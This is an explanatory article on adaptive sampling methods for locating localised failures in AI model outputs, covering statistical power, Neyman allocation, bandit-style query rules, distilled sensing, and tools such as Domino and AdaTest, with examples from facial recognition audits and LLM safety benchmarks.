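# Adaptive sampling to locate localised failures in AI model outputs

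## What is a localised failure, and why can an average score hide it?

A localised failure is a set of inputs on which an AI model fails clearly more often than it does elsewhere, or more often than some stated limit allows. Developers and auditors usually test a model by running it on a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, scoring each output and reporting the share that passed. That average describes the model well if its failures are spread fairly evenly over the inputs, but it can be badly misleading if they cluster. For example, a model might answer 98% of all questions correctly and still get one in eight wrong when a question requires converting between calendars. The 98% would then overstate how reliable the model is for someone who mostly asks such questions.

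Looking for localised failures is expensive, because each test requires a query to the model and a judgement of the output, sometimes by a paid specialist. Auditors therefore often use adaptive sampling, which means using earlier results to choose the next queries, so that they test more where failures have started to appear. (Uniform sampling spreads the queries evenly or at random, regardless of earlier results.) Adaptive sampling complicates the statistics, because the standard methods assume that the auditor chose the tests before seeing any results.

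### Regions, rates and scores

A failure rate is defined relative to an input distribution, the stated mix of inputs that the auditor cares about, such as the questions patients send to a hospital chatbot in a month. A region, often called a "slice" or "subgroup" in the literature, is a set of inputs that share a describable property or lie close together. A region's prevalence is its share of the input distribution. A scoring rule sorts outputs into passes and failures, and a region's failure rate is the probability that an input from that region produces a failing output. The budget is the number of queries, or of scored outputs, that the auditor can use.

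*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) formalises most of this. In the paper, $\mu(S)$ is the prevalence of a region $S$, and $V(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X \in S]$ is the model's average score there, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the score of the response. A failure mode is a region that is large enough to matter, $\mu(S) \ge \epsilon$, and whose average score is below a target, $V(S) < q$. With pass/fail scores, the failure rate is $1 - V(S)$. Without the minimum size $\epsilon$, a single input that the model always gets wrong would count as a failure mode with a failure rate of 100%.

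Even with a minimum size, allowing any subset to count as a region is too permissive for most practical purposes. Suppose a model always gives the same output to the same input, and fails on 2% of inputs. The set of those inputs has a prevalence of 2% and a failure rate of 100%, but knowing this is useless. A helpful region needs a description that someone could apply to a new input before seeing the model's output. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which deals with AI-simulated survey respondents, goes further and recommends that researchers define subgroups before validation, based on the decision at stake rather than the data. An auditor looking for regions that nobody has thought of can't fully follow that advice.

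The scoring rule can also be wrong. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) used an automated judge to label language model responses as safe or unsafe. One author then scored 200 responses by hand without seeing the judge's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed 80% of the time. If a judge's mistakes are concentrated in one kind of response, an auditor will find what looks like a localised failure in the model but is actually an error by the judge.

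### Facial recognition in British policing

In 2025 police forces across Britain were using an algorithm from Cognitec to compare images of unknown people with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the study on which the summary is based, contains less favourable results. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 people from acting and extras agencies and the Police Cadets, taken in 2022 for an earlier evaluation for the Metropolitan Police. It ran 3,914 searches in which the person was absent from a reference database of about 180,000 images, so any candidate scoring above the match threshold was a false positive.

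At a threshold of 0.8, 2.7% of these searches produced a false positive. The rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 0.4% for Black men, and 9.9% for Black women. The standard error on the last figure was 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate for Black women could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, and even the low end of that range is far above the rate for Black men.

An auditor who split the results only by sex would have seen 3.8% for women, and one who split them only by ethnicity would have seen 5.5% for Black subjects. Both splits pool Black women with people for whom the algorithm did much better, which weakens the signal. This is usually called dilution, and it affects coarse regions as well as overall averages.

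The same study shows that measured failure rates depend on the scoring rule and the input distribution. At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm produced no false positives but missed more true matches. At 0.7, the false positive rate was 71.6% for Black women and 32.6% overall. Using the same algorithm and the 0.7 threshold, the laboratory also calculated who would appear as the top-ranked false candidate under different mixes of search images. Black women would make up 37% of those candidates if the mix had equal numbers from each of six groups by ethnicity and sex, but 9% if it followed police arrest numbers.

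*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Claims about localised failures are nearly always about the wider population, so they carry extra uncertainty because only some of it has been sampled.

### Three meanings of "behaves differently"

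An auditor might use "localised failure" to mean that the model falls below a fixed standard in some region. Zhou and colleagues formalise this meaning with their target $q$. It suits a regulator or customer who can name an acceptable failure rate in advance.

The auditor might instead mean that the model does worse in the region than elsewhere, as in the facial recognition study's comparisons between demographic groups. This kind of comparison needs no outside standard, but it requires estimates of performance both in the region and on the rest of the inputs, and both carry sampling error. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (Zhang, 2026), a study of how models inflect Japanese verbs, measures such unevenness with a Disparity Ratio, a region's share of all errors divided by its share of the data. A ratio of 1 means that the region's error rate equals the overall error rate.

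The comparison may also be with a reference model, such as last month's version of the same system. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding fine-grained performance differences between language models, compares models because it is often unclear what would make generated text "incorrect". It is easier to ask which inputs one model handles better than another.

The same results can count as a localised failure under one of these meanings but not another. Take a model that fails on 12% of inputs in one region and 2% elsewhere. The region passes if the limit is 15%, but its failure rate is six times the rate elsewhere. If the previous version failed on 20% of the same inputs, the region has improved. A model that fails on 12% of inputs everywhere would exceed a 10% limit in every region, yet no region would be weak relative to the others. It seems important to settle on one meaning before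 testing, since an auditor who chooses afterwards has three chances to find something to report.

### Four goals that need different samples

To estimate the average failure rate, an auditor can draw inputs at random from the input distribution. To find any failure at all, it is better to test the inputs that seem most likely to fail and stop at the first failure, however atypical that input is. Locating a failing region is harder, because the auditor needs enough queries inside the region to distinguish a raised failure rate from chance, and enough outside to know roughly where it ends. Showing that no failing region exists is harder still, because the auditor must rule out every region above the minimum prevalence, including those nobody has thought to describe.

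Engineers who test safety-critical machines have long made a similar distinction. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: searching for any one disturbance that makes a system violate a safety property (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The survey links the third task to acceptance and certification, where one example of a crash would be of limited use.

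Broadwater and Broadwater have a striking illustration of how far the aims can diverge. They put 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, first collecting five responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, 150. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the small run and 7.54% in the large one. But the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe response went from 771 to 1,554. For someone who wanted the average, nearly all of the second run was a waste of money. For someone who wanted to know which prompts could go wrong, the first run had missed half of them. (These are individual prompts rather than regions, but I would be the same trade-off if each prompt stood for a family of similar ones.)

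Finding failures also conflicts with measuring typical performance. Zhou and colleagues point out that adaptive sampling seeks out hard cases, so its raw results can't support conclusions about how a model usually performs. They stress that one confirmed failure mode proves that a model is not robust, but passing a targeted set of tests does not certify that it is.

### An audit of 64 regions

Suppose an auditor has divided the input distribution into 64 regions of equal prevalence, each holding about 1.56% of inputs. The model fails on 2% of inputs in 63 of the regions and on 12% in the remaining one. The auditor doesn't know whether any region has a higher failure rate, or which one it is. The auditor can make 1,920 queries, an average of 30 per region.

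The overall failure rate is

$$\frac{63 \times 2\% + 1 \times 12\%}{64} \approx 2.16\%.$$

A failing region raises the average failure rate by its share of the inputs times the gap between its failure rate and the rate elsewhere, here $\frac{1}{64} \times 10$ percentage points. If the auditor draws all 1,920 inputs at random, they can expect about 41 failures, compared with about 38 without the failing region.

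Statisticians would use a hypothesis test to judge whether three extra failures mean anything. The auditor keeps to the null hypothesis, in this case that the overall failure rate is 2%, unless the evidence against it is strong. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the auditor's if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.36, so a model with no failing region would produce at least 41 failures in more than a third of audits.

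A Type I error is a report of a failure, or a difference, that doesn't exist. By convention, auditors often accept a 5% chance of one and report a finding only if the p-value is 0.05 or less. With 1,920 queries, a p-value that low requires at least 50 failures. Power is the probability of detecting a failing region that does exist. When the 12% region is present, an audit has only about a 10% chance of reaching 50 failures, so its power is about 10%.

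A confidence interval supports the same conclusion. A 95% interval is a range computed by a method that would include the true rate in 95% of repeated audits. For 41 failures in 1,920 queries, it runs from about 1.6% to 2.9%, which includes both 2% and 2.16%.

This would still not justify declaring the model sound. Cen and Alur discuss a New York City law that requires "statistically significant" bias audits of hiring software without naming a null hypothesis. They point out that a statistically significant result can reject a null hypothesis but never confirm it. When power is 10%, a test will usually fail to reject the null hypothesis whether or not the problem exists.

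To reach 80% power on the overall rate, the auditor would need roughly 51,000 queries, more than 26 times the budget. Even that figure assumes the auditor already knows that the model fails on exactly 2% of inputs elsewhere. Without that knowledge, no sample size can reveal the localised failure from the overall rate alone, because a model that fails on 2.16% of inputs in all 64 regions has the same average. In a real example from NIST, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both a task on reading simple tables and one on logical fallacies, but performance varied more from question to question on the tables task and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the fallacies task.

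The failing region holds 1.6% of the inputs but should produce about 8.7% of the failures, a Disparity Ratio of about 5.6. To see this, the auditor has to score the regions separately and decide how to divide 1,920 queries among them. Separate scoring also creates 64 chances of a false alarm instead of one. Auditors can limit false alarms by controlling either the family-wise error rate (the probability of at least one false report) or the false discovery rate (the expected share of false reports among all reports).

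## How should a fixed number of test queries be divided among known regions?

The best way to divide test queries among regions depends on what the auditor wants to know. To estimate an average failure rate, an auditor should use more queries in regions that are common and whose results vary a lot. To find the worst region, it makes more sense to test where failures have already turned up. An auditor who must give every region a verdict will need extra queries for the borderline cases. A method that reduces the number of queries needed for one purpose by a third may not help with another.

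### Estimating an average or a gap

Suppose region $h$ has prevalence $w_h$ and failure rate $p_h$, and the auditor makes $n_h$ queries there. The natural estimate of the overall failure rate is the average of the observed rates, weighted by prevalence. A single pass/fail result from region $h$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\sum_h \frac{w_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}.$$

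One extra query in region $h$ reduces this sum by roughly $w_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h^2$. If the reduction were larger in some region than elsewhere, the auditor could improve the estimate by moving a query there. At the best allocation the reduction must therefore be the same in every region, which means that

$$n_h \propto w_h\,\sigma_h.$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. In the audit of 64 regions, every region has the same prevalence, so the allocation depends only on $\sigma_h$, which is 0.14 in a region with a 2% failure rate and about 0.325 in the region with a 12% rate. Out of 1,920 queries, Neyman allocation gives about 68 to the failing region and 29 to each of the others. This lowers the variance of the estimated average by only 2.5% compared with 30 queries per region, and the auditor would already have to know the failure rates to calculate the allocation.

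Neyman allocation also may not find the worst region. The failing region has six times the failure rate but gets only 2.3 times as many queries. If a model fails on every input in a region, the standard deviation there is zero, so the region gets as few queries as one where the model never fails. This is sensible for estimating the average, since a single result would determine the region's contribution. A rare region also gets few queries, however badly the model does there.

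An auditor who doesn't know the standard deviations can try to guess them from a cheaper model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a small "surrogate" model answer every benchmark question ten times. They sorted the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers differed in meaning, with a separate group for questions on which all ten answers agreed. They then sampled questions from each group, labelled the larger model's answers and combined the results. The number of labels for group $h$ was proportional to

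$$N_h\left(\sqrt{a_h(1-a_h)} + 0.75\right),$$

where $N_h$ is the number of questions in the group and $a_h$ is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agreed with its most common answer. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the constant 0.75 keeps the allocation fairly even. No group can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another.

Across four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same error, or 22.9% fewer on average. On one benchmark, Liu and colleagues also compared ways of dividing labels among the same five groups. Allocation by group size alone reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of its value under random sampling. Their rule reduced it to 83.7%, and Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations reduced it to 82.8%. Gaps of a few points are probably noise, because at a budget of 100 labels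 their rule appeared to do five points better than the theoretical optimum. The groups reflect difficulty rather than subject matter, so a narrow failing topic could be scattered across all five.

Savings can be much larger when the auditor wants to estimate a gap between two groups and can use a surrogate model to fill in scores for unqueried inputs. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measured gaps in AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Their method, BAFA, starts with a small balanced sample of queries. It then trains two copies of the small language model BERT to match the scores seen so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those scores allow and the other with the smallest. It next queries the inputs on which the two copies disagree most, and repeats the process until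 their estimates of the gap are close.

Hartmann and colleagues first audited a hate speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, giving it an AUC gap of about 0.14. BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 5,956. Most of that difference seems to come from the surrogates rather than the adaptive choice of queries, because stratified sampling with the same kind of BERT bounds needed only 457. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from biographies, and the gap was between roughly 0.02 and 0.045. To reach the same error, BAFA needed 340 queries, stratified sampling needed 1,748, and stratified sampling with BERT bounds needed 512, but BAFA had larger errors than the simpler methods for the first 100 to 120 queries. The researchers say explicitly that they aim to narrow the uncertainty about a population-level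 quantity, which is a different task from finding the worst failure.

### Rules for choosing the next query

Many rules for locating unusual regions come from work on the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payout rates. In an audit, each region is a machine, each query is a pull, and each failure is a payout. The gambler has to balance learning about the machines against winning money, but the auditor only cares about learning, so researchers call the auditor's version "pure exploration".

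One popular approach uses an upper confidence bound (UCB). The auditor computes an optimistic score for each region,

$$\hat p_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_i}},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the observed failure rate after $n_i$ queries. If the auditor fixes $n_i$ in advance, the true rate exceeds this score with probability at most $\delta$. The auditor queries the region with the highest score, updates it and repeats. A region can have a high score because the model often fails there or because the auditor has barely tested it.

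With only 1,920 queries for 64 regions, the second term dominates. For $\delta = 0.05$, it is 39 percentage points after 10 queries and 22 points after 30, whereas the failing region is only 10 points worse than the others. If the observed rates matched the true ones, the auditor would send about 92 queries to the failing region and 29 to each sound region, so 95% of the budget would still go to sound regions. A bound designed for rare failures would be tighter and shift more of the budget to the failing region.

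Thompson sampling replaces the optimistic score with a random draw. The auditor starts with a probability distribution over each region's failure rate and updates it after every result. If all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely at the start, a region with no failures in 10 queries has an expected rate of about 8%, and one with two failures in 10 has an expected rate of 25%. At each step the auditor draws a rate from each region's distribution and queries the region with the highest draw. Most queries go to regions that seem to fail often, but a region with no failures so far is still queried occasionally.

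In successive elimination, the auditor queries every remaining region equally and drops a region once the upper bound on its failure rate falls below the level that would cause concern. This uses more queries on unpromising regions than UCB does, but the remaining regions have samples of equal size, so their results are easy to pool.

In *Adaptive Identification of Populations with Treatment Benefit in Clinical Trials*, Curth, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) compared several such rules on the closely related problem of finding which groups of patients benefit from a drug. The drug's effect corresponds to the failure rate here. They worried that UCB would keep switching between equally good groups and run out of patients before confirming any of them. They also tried subtracting the margin instead of adding it, which keeps the trial focused on the group whose benefit is closest to being confirmed.

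In simulations with ten groups, subtracting the margin led to an earlier first discovery when all the beneficial groups had the same effect. UCB did better when one beneficial group had twice the effect of the other. Sampling the unclassified groups equally was slower than either rule at finding beneficial groups. However, when the trials ran until every group was classified, the sampling rule did not affect their total length, because the hardest group determined when they ended. This suggests that adaptive sampling is most useful when the auditor can stop after finding something.

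Curth and colleagues also simulated trials based on a breast cancer study, with three groups and up to 800 pairs of patients. When the drug helped one group, harmed another and had no effect on the third, their method for confirming groups one at a time succeeded in 97.9% of trials. It identified the first beneficial group after using 46% of the budget on average. A conventional design with one scheduled interim analysis succeeded slightly more often (99.3%) but used 64% of the budget. When all the effects were smaller than the minimum size that interested the researchers, the conventional design declared success in 67% of trials, against 13% for their method. The researchers attribute this difference to their method discarding small effects, and also say their confidence intervals were too conservative.

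One version of successive elimination for drug trials pools the surviving groups and tests for an average benefit. It was faster when the drug helped everyone equally, but groups with no benefit could pass the test because the others raised the average. That might be tolerable in a drug trial, but an auditor who has to name the failing region would be left with a list that includes regions that aren't failing.

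### Sorting regions around a threshold

An auditor might instead need to decide whether each region's failure rate is above or below a limit. The queries should then go to regions near the limit, because a few results are enough to classify a region far from it. In the ten-group simulations, a rule like this was even slower than equal sampling at finding its first beneficial groups, because it began with the groups that were hardest to classify.

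Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, applied a similar idea to individual prompts. Language models can give different responses to the same prompt, so each prompt $m$ has a pass rate $\theta_m$. The researchers wanted to count the prompts with a pass rate above a threshold $\nu$. If $\gamma_m$ is the current probability that prompt $m$ is below the threshold, the variance of the count is

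$$\sum_m \gamma_m(1-\gamma_m).$$

A prompt that is equally likely to be on either side contributes 0.25 to this sum, and one that is 99% certain to be on one side contributes about 0.01. At each step, the algorithm estimates how much one more response to each prompt would reduce the variance, and queries the prompt with the largest expected reduction. The calculation needs a value for $\theta_m$. The greedy version uses the current average estimate, and the Thompson version draws a plausible value at random.

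The researchers compared both versions with querying all prompts in rotation. The greedy version needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than rotation on two benchmarks for AI agents, one with simulated household tasks and the other with questions that require web searches. On MT-Bench, which they used to compare two chat models, it needed less than half as many responses as rotation. It was also slightly more efficient than Thompson sampling, so the extra randomness didn't seem to help. The MT-Bench results show why the count can matter more than the average. Neither model was better on average, but one was reliably preferred on 23 of the 80 prompts and the other on about 20.

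On JailbreakBench (JBB), a set of 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse, adaptive sampling had no significant advantage when the threshold was a refusal rate of 95%. The model exceeded that rate on most prompts, but confirming this took many queries. If all refusal rates are equally likely at the start, an auditor needs 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the true rate is above 95%. The algorithms therefore kept returning to the same large set of well-behaved prompts, much as querying in rotation would. With a threshold of 80%, 13 refusals in a row would be enough, leaving more of the budget for the uncertain prompts. Kher and colleagues found that the greedy version saved 54% to 84% of the budget on JBB when they set the threshold at 80% or lower. Adaptive sampling seems to help only when most regions are easy to settle and a few are not.

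### A two-stage audit of the 64 regions

A simple adaptive plan for the 64 regions needs only one decision partway through. The auditor makes 10 queries in each region, or 640 in total, and drops every region that produces no failures. The remaining 1,280 queries go in equal shares to the regions that are left. (Top-down splitting would instead begin with a few large regions and divide them.)

A sound region produces at least one failure in 10 queries with probability $1-0.98^{10} \approx 18.3\%$, so on average about 11.5 of the 63 sound regions survive the first stage. The failing region survives with probability $1-0.88^{10} \approx 72.2\%$, so about 12 regions remain on average.

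In the second stage, the auditor judges each surviving region only on its new queries. Including the first 10 results would make the survivors look worse than they are, because a region had to produce a failure to survive. The auditor reports a region only if a sound one would have at most a 0.05/64 chance, or about 0.08%, of producing that many failures. With about a dozen regions left to test, the chance of any false report is below 1%.

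Suppose exactly 12 regions survive, including the failing one. Each gets 106 new queries. A sound region has a 0.14% chance of producing at least 8 failures, which is too high, and a 0.03% chance of producing at least 9. The auditor therefore requires 9 failures, and the failing region reaches that number 90% of the time. Averaged over all the possible numbers of survivors, with each region's share of the queries rounded down, the figure is 88%. The chance of both keeping and confirming the failing region is therefore

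$$0.722 \times 0.883 \approx 64\%,$$

or a little under two audits in three. With 30 queries in every region and the same threshold, it would be about 29%. The auditor could also set the threshold at 0.05 divided by the number of surviving regions, which is legitimate because the second-stage data are new. This raises the 64% to about 68%.

Most of the missed cases come from the first stage. In 28% of audits, the failing region produces no failures in its first 10 queries and the auditor never returns to it. The auditor keeps the region but then fails to confirm it in only about 8% of audits. A longer first stage would keep the failing region more often, but it would also keep more sound regions and leave fewer queries to distinguish them from the failing one.

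| First-stage queries per region | Chance that the failing region survives | Average number of survivors | Approximate second-stage queries per survivor | Chance of confirming the failing region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 6.5 | 245 | 47% |
| 10 | 72% | 12.2 | 105 | 64% |
| 15 | 85% | 17.3 | 55 | 50% |

These results depend on the auditor knowing that sound regions fail 2% of the time. They would also change if failure rates varied among the sound regions, since those with slightly higher rates would reach the second stage more often and use up queries there.

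An auditor could also rank the regions with no observed failures by how likely they are to produce one. Broadwater and Broadwater tried this with the AIRBench prompts that had produced no unsafe responses in their five-response run. They trained a model on that run to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, used it to rank these prompts, and checked the ranking against the 150-response run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top tenth (40.8%) produced an unsafe response in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had initially looked safe. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%.

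A much simpler ranking worked almost as well for Qwen. It scored each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar known failures, and the failure rate in its top tenth was 2.40 times the base rate, compared with 2.54 times for the trained model. An auditor with 64 regions might similarly retest a region that resembles one where failures have appeared. This would still miss some failures, since about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth. Tests on a smaller benchmark, StrongREJECT, add little because they contained so few hidden failures, only two in one condition.

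### How weak a signal can adaptive sampling locate?

Repeating the first stage several times gives a procedure called distilled sensing. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) analyses it for $p$ locations, most with a true value of zero and a few with a positive value $\mu$. Each measurement includes Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which the auditor can reduce by using more of a fixed budget on that location. Values are scaled so that an even split of the budget gives noise with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, which makes $\mu$ the signal strength in standard errors under uniform sampling.

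The auditor spends part of the budget measuring every location and drops those with a measurement of zero or less. Noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so this removes about half of the empty locations but usually keeps those with a reasonably strong signal. The auditor then measures the remaining locations and repeats the process, giving each round slightly more than half the budget of the one before. The number of locations falls by about half each time, so the measurements become steadily more precise. The process needs very few rounds, and the paper's formula gives five for 64 locations. After the last round, the auditor reports the locations with measurements above a fixed cutoff.

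With uniform sampling, the auditor can reliably locate the signals by applying a cutoff only if the signal strength $\mu$ is above $\sqrt{2\beta\ln p}$, where $p$ is the number of locations, $p^{1-\beta}$ is the number of signals, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The required strength therefore grows with $p$. Haupt and colleagues proved that distilled sensing can detect whether any signal exists once $\mu$ exceeds a constant, however large $p$ is. Locating the signals still requires $\mu$ to grow with $p$, but the growth can be arbitrarily slow. The share of false reports and the share of missed signals then both approach zero as $p$ increases.

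The benefit is less clear for 64 regions. With a single signal, uniform sampling requires a signal strength of about $\sqrt{2\ln p}$, which is only 2.9 for 64 locations and 5.3 for a million. The constant in the detection theorem depends on how the auditor divides the budget between rounds, but it can't be lower than about 3.5, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement until there are several hundred locations. Distilled sensing may well work better in practice, since researchers often choose such constants to make a proof easier.

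Castro (2014), in *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation*, showed that no adaptive method can do substantially better. Suppose there are $n$ locations, $s$ signals and a total budget of $m$, where one unit of budget gives a measurement with a standard deviation of 1. To detect the signals, the auditor has to spend some of the budget where they are. If the early measurements show nothing, the auditor has no reason to favour those locations, and in the worst case they receive no more than their average share, $sm/n$. The evidence from that share is at most $\frac{\mu^2}{2}\cdot\frac{sm}{n}$. If the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss are to add up to no more than $\varepsilon$, the evidence must be at least $\ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$, so

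$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{2n}{sm}\ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}}.$$

With one unit of budget per location, $m$ equals $n$ and the number of locations cancels out of the bound on $\mu$. For a single signal and a combined error of 10%, $\mu$ must be at least 1.8. To identify all $s$ signals exactly, Castro gives a threshold of $\sqrt{2\ln s}$, which also doesn't depend on $n$. Knowing how the signals are arranged, for example that they are always next to each other, generally doesn't lower the bound for detection, because finding a single signal is enough.

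The theory assumes that all the empty locations have the same known value, that the auditor knows which direction the signals go, and that the noise is Gaussian. The last assumption is a poor fit for an audit with rare failures. With 30 queries per region, the failing region is about 3.9 standard errors above the others, well over the 2.9 that uniform sampling needs in theory. Yet the exact calculation gave uniform sampling only a 29% chance of confirming it. A sound region produces an average of 0.6 failures in 30 queries, and the Gaussian approximation badly underestimates the chance of 3 or 4. For an audit of this size, calculating the exact probabilities is better than relying on the Gaussian limits.

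## How do auditors search when the regions are not listed in advance?

The rules for dividing queries all require a list of regions, which auditors often don't have. The inputs may be free text or images that nobody has sorted by topic, or the model may fail on a property that nobody thought to record. If the 64 regions in the example had no labels, an auditor who drew 1,920 inputs at random would still see about 41 failures. But only three or four would come from the failing region, and no label would show that they came from the same one.

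When inputs have recorded attributes, such as nationality, an auditor can search combinations of them, as the tool Slice Finder does. For unstructured inputs, researchers have mostly tried grouping existing failures by similarity or writing new tests that build on earlier failures. Some newer systems organise test writing as a tree search to balance trying new topics against further testing of known weaknesses.

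### Grouping failures already collected

Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays sometimes rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. They then miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, where a miss is most dangerous. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show why an auditor might need to find a region that no data field records. Its method, also called Domino, works on a labelled dataset on which the auditor has already run the model.

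Domino first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs get similar lists. These embeddings place images and phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a dog".

It then fits a mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of several groups. Each group has its own share of the data, its own bell-shaped cloud in the embedding space, and its own probabilities for the correct label and for the model's prediction. Domino chooses these quantities to maximise

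$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $S_j$ is membership of group $j$, and input $i$ has embedding $z_i$, correct label $y_i$ and prediction $\hat y_i$. If $\gamma$ were zero, Domino would group inputs purely by similarity, and successes and failures could end up together. A larger $\gamma$ favours groups in which the same error recurs, such as collapsed lungs that the model calls healthy, but the members may then have little else in common.

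Finally, Domino looks for a phrase that describes each group. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the remainder. The subtraction removes what the group shares with the rest of that class. The phrase matters because the groups depend partly on correct labels, which an auditor usually doesn't have for a new input.

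To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one region where the model was known to be weak. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The researchers created weaknesses by making one kind of input rare, by making the target correlate with some other feature, or by corrupting some of the labels. Domino found 36% of the weak regions, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

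The scoring was fairly lenient. It was based on how many of the ten inputs that Domino placed most firmly in a group belonged to the weak region. A group could get a perfect score while covering only a small part of the region, so a high score is little evidence that Domino finds the region's edges. Every setting also contained a weak region, so the 36% measures power, and the experiment can't show how often Domino would report a group in a sound model.

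The results also varied by type of weakness. When the weakness came from a correlation, simply sorting the inputs by correct label and prediction worked better than the mixture model. For photographs, the phrase that Domino ranked first named the weak region in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of weakness.

Domino makes no new queries, so it doesn't use earlier failures to choose what to test next. Finding each failure therefore takes as many scored outputs as it would under random testing, about 46 in the audit of 64 regions. A region with three or four observed failures would also give the mixture model very little data, and Eyuboglu and colleagues list faint weaknesses as a problem for future work.

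### Do the groups lead people to correct hypotheses?

Someone still has to work out what a group of similar failures has in common and whether the model really does worse on inputs of that kind. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs, then ran Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, on photographs of five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. For comparison, they made groups by drawing the model's errors at random.

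Each student saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, the student looked at 20 photographs and described the kind of photograph on which the model seemed to do badly. The researchers then gathered up to 40 photographs that fitted the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of that object in general.

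The researchers found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses. The students were right 73% of the time with Domino's groups, 49% with PlaneSpot's and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The students therefore often spotted a real weakness even when the errors had not been grouped.

A hypothesis that fitted its group well was no more likely to be correct than hypotheses in general. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods are designed to find groups with many errors. Suppose a model misses broccoli on pizza no more often than it misses other broccoli. A clustering method could still group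 the few pizza photographs that the model got wrong, and the group would look coherent but suggest a weakness the model doesn't have.

The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different explanations. This was a small study of one model, but it is a strong reason to check any description on new inputs before acting on it.

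### Writing new tests from old failures

An auditor who can keep querying the model can search for failures rather than wait for them to turn up at random. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, in which a person and a language model write tests together. A test is an input with an expectation about the output, for example that a sentiment classifier shouldn't label "I am a racial minority" as negative.

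In AdaTest, a person starts with a few tests on one topic. AdaTest prompts a language model, GPT-3 in the experiments, with about seven of them to generate dozens of similar tests. It runs these on the model under test and sorts them by how badly that model did, worst first. The person looks only at the top few, throws out the invalid ones, and files the rest under the topic or a new subtopic. The accepted tests go into the next prompt, with the worst failures near the end, where they most influence what GPT-3 writes.

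Near misses, not only outright failures, can guide this search if the model under test outputs a confidence score, which shows progress that a plain pass or fail would not. One user began with the sentence "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier correctly gave no chance of being positive. Suggestions about disappointing pizza and Thai escargot raised the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer to 0.28 and then 0.6. It reached 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

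In one study, ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, a tool for writing tests from templates. Another 24 people with no technical background looked for acceptable political statements that a content moderation model would label as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they typed their own sentences. However, they always used AdaTest second, and Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain up to a 2.5-fold improvement.

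AdaTest saves human time by using more queries, since the model under test has to answer every suggestion, including those nobody reads. This is worthwhile when queries are cheap and the tool can score outputs automatically, but it wouldn't be if a paid specialist had to judge each output.

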